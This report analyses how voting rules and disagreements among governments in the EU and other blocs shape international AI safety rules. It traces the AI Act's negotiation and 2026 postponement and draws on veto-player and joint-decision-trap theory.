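# How divisions inside blocs of states limit their power to set international AI safety rules

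## Which groups of states make AI safety rules, and how do they decide?

No world authority can set binding safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Rules that reach across borders come from groups of governments, including the 27 countries of the European Union (EU), alliances such as NATO, and looser sets of countries that sign declarations at summits. In this report, a bloc means any group of states that makes or represents policy jointly, whether by law, treaty or political agreement.

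The members of a bloc rarely want the same thing. One has AI companies to protect, another buys its AI from abroad, and a third worries mostly about its army. How much these differences matter depends on whether the other members can outvote one that disagrees or must either persuade it or go ahead without it.

### Binding law, consensus and signatures

An EU regulation is binding law that applies directly in every member country, even one whose government voted against it. The AI Act of 2024 is such a regulation. In her introduction to the Act, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes that regulators around the world have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules (Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*).

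Alliances and many treaty bodies act by consensus, meaning they adopt a text without a vote when no member formally objects. At NATO, officials circulate a draft and revise it until none of the 32 governments opposes it. The alliance adopted its 2021 AI strategy this way. No NATO court can fine a member for ignoring the strategy, so each government carries it out as far as it chooses.

Coalitions of signatories have even fewer formal procedures. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. No government can veto such a text, because the others can sign without it, but drafters who badly want a particular signature may weaken the text to get it. A signatory that later does nothing risks little more than embarrassment.

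Some states belong to several of these groups. The EU signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside six of its own members. In foreign policy, the EU acts like a consensus body.

### How the EU votes

EU governments vote in the Council of the European Union, where one minister represents each country. The Council's official guide, *How does the Council vote?*, lists three voting rules. Procedural matters need a simple majority of 14 governments. Unanimity, which lets any one member block a decision, is required for a list of subjects that governments regard as sensitive, including foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, the EU's long-term budget and the harmonisation of indirect taxes. The Council uses a qualified majority for about 80% of legislation.

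A qualified majority requires votes in favour from at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), and those states must hold at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more opponents who represent more than 35% of the population can therefore stop a law as a blocking minority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, the population test does not apply when fewer than four governments oppose, so Germany, France and Italy could not defeat a proposal alone, even though they have close to half of the EU's people. Small countries can also block a law if 13 of them oppose it, because only 14 states remain in favour.

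Abstention has opposite effects under the two main rules. Under unanimity it does not block a decision, so a government with doubts can let a foreign-policy measure pass by abstaining. Under qualified majority it counts as a vote against, so a few hesitant governments can help defeat a law that none of them openly opposes. Consensus is closer to unanimity, because one government can block a decision by objecting and silence counts as agreement.

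Which rule applies to a given law depends on the treaty article that serves as its legal basis. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, which covers measures that bring national laws into line so that the EU's internal market can work, and which excludes taxation. Laws under Article 114 follow the ordinary legislative procedure: the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text, and both the Council, by qualified majority, and the directly elected European Parliament must approve it. (A few provisions on biometric identification and similar police uses rest on Article 16, which concerns personal data.)

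The EU treated AI safety as a market question in its AI Act. According to the preamble, some member states had begun to explore national AI rules, and 27 diverging sets of rules would have made it harder to sell AI across borders. Smuha names this worry as one of two motives for the Act, along with the wish to protect people's health, safety and rights. Because the EU treated the Act as a market measure, no single government could veto it.

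Even so, the Act took just over three years to pass. The Commission published its draft in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, an information service on EU policy, the Council settled its position in December 2022, the Parliament settled its own in June 2023, and the two reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after governments had fought hard over several parts of the text. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

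Governments kept AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" out of the Act (Article 2(3)). An essay on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, traces the clause to the final stage of the negotiations and places it in a long history of member states keeping national security outside EU law. The Act's rules, which a majority can pass and amend, therefore cover an AI system in a hospital but not one that serves only an army. A common EU position on military AI would have to come through foreign and security policy, where any government can block a decision.

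### Who negotiates for the EU

The EU negotiates binding agreements with outsiders under Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. The Commission recommends that talks begin, unless the agreement mainly concerns foreign and security policy, in which case the High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, does so. The Council then authorises the talks and names the negotiator. It may also issue negotiating directives and appoint a committee that the negotiator must consult. Once a text exists, the Council takes one decision to authorise the signature and another to conclude the agreement, which makes it binding. Parliament must receive full information at every stage, and its consent is necessary if the agreement covers a field in which it makes law jointly with the Council.

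The Council acts by qualified majority at every stage of making a treaty, except where an ordinary EU law on the subject would require unanimity. A treaty covering the same subjects as the AI Act would need a qualified majority and Parliament's consent, while a treaty on military AI would need unanimity. Any member state can also ask the EU's Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot take effect unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the EU treaties.

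Two other articles limit what a dissenting member can do. Under Article 216, an agreement the EU concludes binds all member states, including any that were outvoted. Under Article 3(2), only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules, so a member state cannot lawfully sign its own treaty on a matter the AI Act already settles. The EU has already used Article 218 for AI once, in September 2024, when it signed a convention on AI and human rights drawn up by the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states.

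These articles apply to binding agreements, but much AI diplomacy happens through summit declarations, joint statements and private talks with companies, where each government is largely free to speak for itself.

### The AI Act in outline

Smuha describes the Act as essentially a product-safety law. It sorts AI systems by risk, sets stricter requirements for riskier ones, and applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever the company is based.

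The strictest rules are outright bans. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build face-recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth covers AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and applies from 2 December 2026. Fines under the Act go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

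High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones. Some are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone tools for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or judging creditworthiness. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and test its accuracy and security. The law presumes that a company has complied if it follows the technical standards of the European standardisation bodies. Those standards are late, and many national authorities were late too, so the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The duties for stand-alone tools moved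 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

National authorities do most of the enforcement for these systems. Each government must appoint a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale, and a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can impose fines. Governments choose these authorities themselves. Germany, for example, picked its accreditation body as the notifying authority and its network regulator for market surveillance. Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, counted 88 national duties in the Act, 55 of which were kinds of enforcement work. A European AI Board, with one representative per country, advises and coordinates but cannot overrule a national authority. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament,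 reports that researchers see a risk of uneven enforcement in this arrangement.

Different rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must keep technical documentation, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The most capable models are classed as having "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Their providers must also evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

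The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these rules alone. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, order a model off the market and issue fines of up to 3% of global turnover. The Office prefers to begin with technical talks and use these powers only if talks fail.

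The Omnibus also put more AI systems under the Office's supervision. Under the amended Article 75, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in several areas, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control, banking and the courts, even when the model and the system come from one company. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

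Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the duties for general-purpose models, and most providers of the most advanced models have signed it. A provider may rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate, but signing does not bring the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

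The rules for the most powerful models depend on one office in Brussels, while the rules for a hiring tool depend mostly on 27 administrations with different budgets and priorities.

### Credible standards, and where division can damage them

A credible standard is a rule that a bloc has agreed, that it enforces, and that firms and other states expect to last. Companies must spend money on compliance before a rule takes effect, so a company that expects a postponement has good reason to wait. A foreign legislature also has little reason to copy a rule that may soon change. The Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before their general start date. Companies that had bet on a delay were right, while those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to.

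Members that dislike a proposed rule can block it, slow it down or trade their consent for exceptions. Blocking it takes only one government under unanimity or consensus, but at least four under the usual EU voting rule.

After a bloc adopts a rule, a member can still undermine it when carrying it out. This is one form of defection, which means acting against a rule or position that the bloc has adopted, either openly or by not applying it. For example, a government can, without announcing any opposition, appoint the authority responsible for the rule late or give it too few staff. The implementation gap is the difference between what members agreed to and what they have put into practice. It can also grow without ill will, since some governments lack the people to apply the rule.

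The last point where divisions can weaken a bloc is its dealings with outsiders. A foreign government or large company that dislikes a common rule can approach members one by one, offering investment to one and threatening another with tariffs, or it can wait for the bloc to change its position. Problems at one point tend to spread to the others. For example, a vague compromise lets each government apply the rule in its own way, and outsiders who notice that nobody enforces a rule have less reason to accept it.

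## What do unanimity and majority voting do to the rules a bloc can agree on?

A government that dislikes a proposed rule has more leverage when the others need its vote to pass it. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much more.

### Three governments and one rule

In a simplified example, three governments are negotiating an AI rule whose strictness can range from 0 (no rule) to 100. The lenient government wants 20, the moderate one 60 and the strict one 80. No rule exists yet, so each government accepts any proposal closer to its preferred level than 0 is.

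The lenient government wants a rule of 20. Having no rule and having a rule of 40 are both 20 points from that, so it rejects anything stricter than 40. The moderate and strict governments would both take any rule on the scale over none. Under unanimity, nothing above 40 can pass, even though two of the three governments want at least 60. Under a two-thirds majority, the moderate and strict governments can pass a rule without the lenient one. They have no reason to go below 60 or above 80, and 70 is the midpoint.

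The ceiling under unanimity is twice what the most lenient member wants. Adding a fourth government that wanted 50 would leave the ceiling unchanged, while adding one that wanted 10 would cut it to 20. If the lenient government wanted 35, unanimity would also allow 70. The gap between the most lenient member and the rest therefore matters most, and adding members lowers the ceiling only if one of them is more lenient still. The others can also raise the ceiling, for example by giving the lenient government money or a concession on another subject.

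Once a rule is in force, governments compare new proposals with that rule instead of with 0, and the results change.

| Rule in force | Where all three would agree to move it | Where two of the three would agree to move it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Up to 40 | Anywhere up to 100 |
| 40 | Nowhere | Between 40 and 80 |
| 60 | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| 70 | Nowhere | Between 50 and 70 |

Under unanimity, any rule between 20 and 80 stays where it is, because the lenient government refuses to tighten it and the strict one refuses to loosen it. Majority voting moves the rule towards 60, whether it starts above or below. The compromise of 70 holds only until the moderate government votes with the lenient one. Majority voting lets a bloc adopt stricter rules but also makes them easier to weaken, which is a problem for a standard that firms should expect to last. The EU used the same voting rule to pass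 the AI Act in 2024 and to postpone its high-risk duties in 2026.

### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the general theory behind examples like this one in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). He defined a veto player as a person or group who must agree before a policy can change, and he measured a policy's stability by its "winset", the set of alternatives that could defeat it. In the example, under unanimity, the winset of having no rule reaches up to 40, and the winset of an existing rule of 40 is empty.

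Tsebelis argues that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when veto players that are groups are more cohesive internally. He was writing about presidents, parliamentary chambers and coalition parties in national politics, but the theory also applies to blocs. When the Council needs unanimity, each of the 27 governments is a veto player. When it decides by qualified majority, no single government is a veto player, but the Council as a whole is one, alongside the European Parliament.

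A body that decides by majority can accept a wider range of changes when its members disagree, because several different majorities can form. Tsebelis illustrated this with three legislators who must set both a defence budget and a social security budget. Unless their preferred budgets lie on a straight line, two of the three can always find a combination they both prefer to the current one. A divided Council can therefore change its position more easily than a united one, in either direction.

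Tsebelis took no side on whether policy stability is good. People who dislike the current policy will want a system that can change it quickly, and people who like it will want the opposite. Both preferences are reasonable for AI safety, because the technology can make a rule outdated within a year or two, but a company planning a compliance programme needs the rule to stay the same.

### The joint-decision trap

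In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1988) described how a bloc can end up with a policy that hardly anyone defends. He wanted to explain why the European Community, the EU's forerunner, neither advanced nor fell apart. He had seen something similar in West Germany, where from 1969 the federal and regional governments jointly planned and financed university building, regional industrial policy and farm modernisation.

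In both systems, central decisions depended directly on the agreement of the member governments, and that agreement had to be unanimous or nearly so. Scharpf argued that the effect of such a system depends on what happens when talks fail. In a first negotiation, failure leaves every government free to act alone, so a government signs only if the deal is better for it than acting alone. Once a common policy exists, failure leaves that policy in force, so one satisfied member can preserve it even if circumstances have changed so much that it no longer does what its founders wanted.

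Members may also have given up the right to act alone in that field, in which case they can neither fix the common policy nor replace it with their own.

Scharpf's main European example was the Common Agricultural Policy, which kept farm prices well above world levels. Consumers paid the high prices, and taxpayers paid to store and sell off the surpluses. West Germany had insisted on high prices to protect its farmers' incomes, and it paid much of the cost. By the time the Germans understood how fast the costs would grow, they could not change the policy without every member state's consent. The Community partly reformed the policy in 1984, when its money was running short.

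The joint-decision trap also blocks its own reform, because every government that could change the system prefers it to the nearest alternative. Scharpf observed that governments sceptical of integration would rather accept an unwelcome compromise on substance than weaken their veto, and that even enthusiastic governments hedged when asked to give up theirs.

He limited the argument to lasting arrangements that are hard to leave, so it does not apply to a summit declaration on AI. It fits the AI Act only in part. The Act stops governments from passing their own laws on matters it settles, but they can amend it by qualified majority. In military AI the EU has no common rule that could become hard to change, and when talks fail each government keeps setting its own policy.

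Scharpf also expected that formally switching to majority voting might change little, because governments would keep protecting one another's vetoes. He was too pessimistic about market law, where governments now outvote one another, although ministers usually look for wide agreement first.

### Why some blocs keep unanimity

If unanimity produces weak rules that are then hard to change, its popularity among international organisations needs explaining. Most of these organisations cannot force a member to obey. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, working paper 2003, journal article 2006) starts from that fact and models a group whose joint action works only if every member takes part.

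A two-member example shows why members may break a voting rule they both agreed to. Joint action gives each member a benefit of 1, but costs a supporter 0.5 and an opponent 1.2. If they disagree and both act anyway, the supporter gains 0.5 and the opponent loses 0.2, for a combined gain of 0.3. Neither knows in advance which side it will be on in future disputes, so both would agree to act whenever either wants to. But once a dispute arises, the opponent does better by staying out, and the action then fails.

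A member that opposes an action will comply only if it expects to gain enough from later rounds. Suppose each member has an even chance of favouring any future action, independently of the other. The arrangement is then worth an average of 0.2 per round to each. A member that could save 0.2 today by ending the arrangement permanently will comply as long as it values each round at least half as much as the one before. If it values the future less than that, majority voting collapses and the two can act only when both want to, as under unanimity.

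Using the general version of their model, Maggi and Morelli predicted that majority voting survives more easily where governments are stable and the organisation makes decisions often, because an outvoted member then has more to lose by leaving. Payments to the losing side also help. They also predicted that similar members are more likely to adopt majority voting, even though they need it less, because each expects to be outvoted rarely. For organisations that only partly meet these conditions, the best arrangement in the model is majority voting on low-stakes questions and unanimity on high-stakes ones. The EU's division of subjects between the two rules looks much like this.

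In the example of the three governments, a two-thirds vote for a rule of 70 does little if the lenient government ignores it and AI companies can move to its territory. A rule of 40 that all three apply might protect people better. The EU can risk outvoting some of its members because its court can fine them. NATO and the groups that sign summit declarations have no such court, so their majority votes on AI would be closer to recommendations.

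### Blocking a law in the Council

The EU's qualified majority rule is between unanimity and simple majority. It gives large countries a lot of weight but gives none of them a veto. Blocking a law takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. Germany has about 19% of the population, France 15% and Italy 13%, so together they have about 47% but are one government short. When the three resisted binding rules for general-purpose AI models in late 2023, support from any fourth country, even Malta with about 0.1% of the population, would have let them block the AI Act.

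A blocking minority needs fewer governments when it includes the largest countries. Germany and France together have about 34% of the EU's population, so they need two more partners with a little over 1% between them. A blocking minority that includes none of the three largest countries needs about eight governments.

A group of governments close to these thresholds rarely has to vote a law down, because the government chairing the negotiations counts likely opponents and softens the text until too few remain to block it. Reluctant governments can therefore still win concessions under majority voting if enough of them object.

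### A tax that failed and a tariff that passed

The EU's failure to agree on a digital services tax shows how a unanimity rule can block a proposal. In March 2018 the European Commission proposed a 3% tax on the revenue that large digital companies earn in the EU from online advertising, online marketplaces and the sale of user data. It expected the tax to raise about €5 billion a year. EU rules on indirect taxes need the unanimous agreement of member states, and Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland objected. France and Germany narrowed the proposal to a tax on advertising alone, but finance ministers still gave up on it in March 2019.

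The four opponents hold about 6% of the EU's population. If a qualified majority had been enough, they could not have blocked the tax by themselves, although Germany's doubts might have brought others to their side. After the EU tax failed, countries that wanted it passed their own. France introduced a 3% tax in 2019, Austria a 5% tax on online advertising in 2020, Italy a 3% tax the same year and Spain another in 2021. Companies faced several national taxes with different rules, the kind of patchwork the AI Act's drafters wanted to avoid. The United States, home to most of the affected companies, opened trade investigations into the taxes and threatened tariffs on those countries.

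Six years after the tax proposal, the Commission wanted extra tariffs on electric cars made in China, which it had found to be unfairly subsidised. On 4 October 2024, ten governments representing about 46% of the EU's population voted in favour. Five voted against, including Germany, whose carmakers feared retaliation, and 12 abstained. An ordinary law would have failed with that result, but the tariffs, of up to 35.3% on top of the usual 10%, took effect at the end of the month.

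The tariffs passed because trade-defence measures follow a special procedure, under which the Commission may go ahead if there is no qualified majority for or against. To block them, Germany therefore needed 15 governments representing 65% of the population to vote against, but only four others joined it. The governments that abstained could avoid offending either Beijing or Brussels, and in effect left the decision to the Commission.

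The electric-car vote is better evidence for the importance of the default than for the claim, sometimes made, that a divided EU can act. The side that has to assemble a majority is at a disadvantage, and in this procedure that was the side that opposed action. The AI Act uses a similar procedure for some updates. The Commission can change certain parts of the law, including the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. These changes take effect unless the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council objects, so a few reluctant governments can do little to stop them.

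### Who vetoes EU foreign policy

Ovádek compiles a list of vetoes by EU governments by hand from public sources and keeps it on *euverse*, a website of public data on the EU. At the end of March 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that the list contained 48 vetoes since mid-2011, including 21 by Hungary and seven by Poland. No other country had cast more than a few.

The list has 48 vetoes in about 15 years, or only about three a year, and the number for foreign policy alone is lower because the list also covers budget decisions and the admission of new members. It was compiled by hand from public records, so it misses proposals that officials never put forward because they knew someone would object. It may also overstate the damage, since governments sometimes back down. FIIA, a Finnish foreign-policy institute, describes several cases in which Hungary withdrew its veto after key governments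 pushed hard. In December 2023 Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, went out for coffee while the other leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine.

Governments also use vetoes to extract unrelated concessions. In March 2026 Orbán blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that he had already accepted on terms that shielded Hungary from liability. Verfassungsblog (2026) called this "bad-faith reneging on his own word" and pointed to the Hungarian election due three weeks later. Offering reluctant members something in return for their consent raises the ceiling in the three-government example, but it also gives members a reason to pretend to be reluctant.

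Orbán lost that election in April, but the law professors Matthias Goldmann and Alberto Alemanno argue in Verfassungsblog's *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (2026) that Hungary was not the only source of vetoes. Slovakia has to some extent replaced Hungary as the most pro-Russian government in the Council, they write, and Germany has blocked sanctions against Israeli politicians and restrictions on goods from Israeli settlements. They expect whichever government has the strongest private stake in a question to derail the common policy on it.

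### Unity without majority voting

The EU has nevertheless held together on some contested questions without a majority vote, including two studied in *United We Stand?* (Groenleer and Van Schaik, 2007). Each government had a veto over the EU's position on creating the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide. In the negotiations on how to carry out the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, majority voting was legally possible, but ministers decided by consensus because any country could have negotiated for itself.

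EU members were divided at first in both cases. At the conference that founded the court in 1998, Britain and France sided with the United States on important points, and changed position only after winning exceptions that protected their own nationals. At the climate talks in The Hague in 2000, Britain tried to strike a last-minute deal with the United States. When the attempt failed, Britain quarrelled publicly with France, which was then speaking for the EU. Governments seem to have learned from these quarrels that they were stronger when they acted together.

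American opposition then pushed the Europeans closer together. In 2002 the United States asked European governments one by one to sign agreements that would keep Americans out of the International Criminal Court's reach. Britain, Italy and Spain showed some interest. The foreign ministers unanimously adopted guidelines that left members free to sign within limits, but no member had signed by the time Groenleer and Van Schaik wrote. When President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, EU leaders promised to meet their target alone if necessary, and Italy dropped its reservations. The protocol entered into force in 2005, after 141 states had ratified it.

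In the two cases Groenleer and Van Schaik studied, most governments had wanted similar things from the start, and they thought unity was less likely where governments did not. They also doubted that formal voting rules do much to create agreement among governments that want different things, and called for more research on strategic subjects such as energy and security. Because the EU spoke with one voice in both cases, the study cannot show how often it fails to.

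This fits the three-government example fairly well. If the lenient government wanted 50, unanimity would not block any rule on the scale. European governments had little to fear from a criminal court for atrocities, but they are less likely to start with similar positions on AI. Some have AI companies to protect and others have none, and on military AI, several have weapons programmes.

### Proposals to extend majority voting

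After Orbán's defeat, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen renewed her call for majority voting in foreign policy. In a joint letter on 1 September 2026, 11 governments asked for limits on vetoes (Euronews, *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy*, 2026). The signatories include France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands (Hürriyet Daily News, *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*). The 11 countries have more than 60% of the EU's population but only 11 of its 27 votes.

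The letter asks for changes short of abolishing unanimity. The 11 want governments to stop tying foreign-policy decisions to unrelated disputes, examine what the current treaties already permit, and make more use of "constructive abstention", which lets a government opt out of applying a decision while accepting that it commits the EU. A member reluctant to back a common position on military AI could then abstain, but outside countries would face a rule that not every EU member had to apply. In October the Commission took up a related idea, requiring only a majority for some steps in membership talks, according to DTT-NET's *EU Commission picks up old idea of Germany, France, Slovenia and EP* (2026).

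A fuller change could come through Article 31(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which lets national leaders move foreign-policy decisions to qualified majority without rewriting the treaty. The leaders must agree to this unanimously, as Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orban is gone. Now the EU unanimity rule should go too* (2026) points out, which is almost exactly Scharpf's trap. Table.Media's *Foreign policy* (2026) reported in April that smaller member states were slowing the change.

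Opponents of majority voting object partly on principle. *Is the EU done with member states using vetoes* (Kiorri and Yilmaz, 2026) sets out the argument that the EU is a union of sovereign states, so no government should have to accept decisions that cut against its fundamental interests. Small countries also fear that large ones would dominate. Goldmann and Alemanno reply that unanimity protects small countries badly, because a large government can insist on its concerns while a small one that wants goodwill on other matters gives way. They may be right about most small states, but their own examples include Hungary, which gained a lot from its veto. The self-enforcement problem also raises a practical worry. Governments that agreed to share power because they had a veto may comply less willingly, or try to take powers back, once others can outvote them.

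Goldmann and Alemanno are more hopeful about choosing a different legal basis. The EU phased out Russian fuel imports under its trade powers, which need only a qualified majority. In December 2025 it used a treaty article for economic emergencies to freeze Russian central bank assets, replacing a freeze that governments had to renew unanimously every six months. IEP@BU's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* suggested that that month's decisions might mark the beginning of the end of unanimity in foreign policy, but Hungary vetoed the Ukraine loan about three months later.

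The AI Act uses the same technique by resting on market law. The technique works only if a measure's main aim and content belong to the chosen field, and the Court of Justice can annul a law based on the wrong article. Rules on exporting AI systems might qualify as trade policy. Rules on how armies use AI would be much harder to fit into another field, and even the switch under Article 31(3) excludes decisions with military or defence implications.

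## How did disagreements among governments shape and delay the EU's AI Act?

No single government could veto the AI Act, because it rests on market law and needed only a qualified majority. Disagreement among governments still nearly defeated it in the winter of 2023–24, when France, Germany and Italy wanted weaker rules for the most powerful AI models than the European Parliament would accept. In 2026 almost every government wanted to postpone part of the Act, but a dispute over AI in industrial products nearly kept them from doing so in time.

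### The paper of November 2023

The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI by its use. It set requirements for a tool that sorted job applications, for example, but no separate ones for the general model inside it. This approach became hard to defend after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and thousands of products began to depend on a few large models, which the negotiators called foundation models. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for rules that would have required the providers of all such models to find and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, and document and register each model. By October, negotiators from the Parliament and the Council were moving towards a tiered scheme that reserved the heavier duties for the most powerful models.

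On 10 November 2023, French and German officials asked to take the planned rules on foundation models out of the Act, and the Parliament's negotiators ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, who attended as adviser to a German member of the Parliament, later said he would have put the Act's chances at "0% or 10%" as he left the room, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

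About a week later the French, German and Italian governments set out their alternative in a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters story in the Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would also have to write model cards, short documents that describe a model to the people who use it. The governments reasoned that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", as quoted by TechInformed. They proposed no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Table.Media, which had a copy of the paper, described the codes as an interim arrangement that the governments preferred to untested legal norms.

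A developer would have had to follow a "mandatory" code, but at first nobody could have fined it for breaking one. For example, the law would have covered OpenAI's ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath it (Fortune, 2023). According to Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the negotiations for Euractiv, the Parliament thought it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful AI and leave the burden on smaller companies.

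France and Germany each had a young company that hoped to compete with American companies. Cédric O, a co-founder of France's Mistral AI, led its lobbying. He is a former digital minister and an ally of President Emmanuel Macron. Germany's Aleph Alpha had money from the software company SAP and the engineering company Bosch. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Chancellor Olaf Scholz took part in some of this contact, and the company's founder met the entire cabinet at its retreat in August.

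These contacts show that lobbyists had access to the governments, but not whether lobbying changed the governments' minds. The French government already believed that Europe had missed out on the internet and social media and must not fall behind again, as Briganti (2024) reported for the Italian news agency ANSA. Italy signed the paper without having a leading AI start-up to defend. American companies also stood to gain, because OpenAI and Google would have escaped binding duties along with Mistral. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes the European start-ups as unexpected helpers of the large American firms. Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*.

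### The deal of December 2023

On 21 November Table.Media reported that binding rules for models had no foreseeable qualified majority in the Council, and that the joint paper had met with rejection in the Parliament. The Council and the Parliament could each block the Act, but neither could pass its own version alone. Both also had reason to settle before the parliamentary elections of June 2024, because an unfinished law might have waited many months for the new Parliament to take it up.

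Negotiators found common ground on AI models early on 7 December, but a dispute over police use of AI then held them up until late on the evening of 8 December. The session took about 36 hours.

Negotiators settled on the Act's two tiers, with documentation and copyright duties for every general-purpose model and safety duties only for models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the upper tier.

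The three governments got the codes they wanted, now called codes of practice, but backed by binding duties and fines. A provider that ignores the codes must still meet those duties.

At the time, probably only the largest American models had used that much computing power, so the extra duties did not apply to Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Mistral also benefited because the Act exempts openly released models from some documentation duties, as long as they carry no systemic risk.

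### From a possible blocking minority to a unanimous vote

The governments' ambassadors still had to approve the deal. In January 2024 Austria, France, Germany and Italy all had reservations, according to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*, and together they had enough votes to block it. The French economy ministry called for new talks with the Parliament. PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy* reported that Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency, replied that there was no time. Belgium offered the other governments the text unchanged and kept to a tight schedule, partly to limit last-minute lobbying.

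The four dissenters wanted different things. France wanted lighter rules for AI models, while Austria worried about data protection and thought the police had too much room to use facial recognition and similar tools. A blocking minority can reject a law without agreeing on why, but to win a concession its members have to agree on what to ask for. A concession on AI models would not have addressed Austria's concerns.

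Germany gave way first. Its digital minister, Volker Wissing of the liberal FDP, had opposed the rules against the wishes of his coalition partners, but he dropped his objections on 30 January. That left three governments with about 30% of the EU's population, and a blocking minority required one more government and several more percentage points. Italy held the rotating presidency of the G7, where AI was a main topic that year, and preferred to avoid a public dispute. The French government was divided. The economy ministry disliked the text, but according to Bertuzzi the culture ministry wanted its protections for authors and artists, and the interior ministry was satisfied with its exceptions for the police.

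On 2 February 2024 all 27 ambassadors approved the Act. In return, the French government obtained concessions including regular updates of the computing threshold and a mention of business secrecy in the preamble, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. A source told the agency that the text had changed little in the final weeks. The French economy ministry explained its change of position by saying "we have been heard", though it would have had reason to say so even if it had won little.

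### What the opposition cost

| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Three-government paper, November 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duties on every model provider | Binding, including risk reduction | Codes of conduct and model cards | Binding, but limited to documentation, copyright and training data |
| Extra duties for the most powerful models | No separate tier | None | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
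| Fines | Yes | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Role of codes | Voluntary addition to the law | Substitute for the law | Means of showing compliance |

The Parliament's text required every provider to look for risks and reduce them, but the Act requires this only of providers in the upper tier. The three governments were only partly responsible for this change, because the negotiators had been discussing tiers before the paper appeared. The Act kept the fines and the binding duties.

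The opposition caused little delay. Negotiators finished in early December 2023, as planned, and France's manoeuvres in January did not postpone the vote. The opposition's effect on expectations is harder to judge. France attached conditions to its approval. It wanted the EU to apply the Act without hampering competitive European models or overburdening companies with duties for high-risk systems, and to reconsider how it identifies models with systemic risk. The Commission still had about 20 follow-up acts to write, so a company that disliked the rules could reasonably hope for another chance to influence them.

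The Parliament was probably the main reason that divisions in the Council did not produce a weak law in 2023. Its negotiators were united on binding rules for models and knew that the three governments could not assemble a majority for their own version. In 2026 the roles reversed over AI in products, with the Parliament wanting looser rules and most governments defending the existing ones.

### Late standards and the idea of a pause

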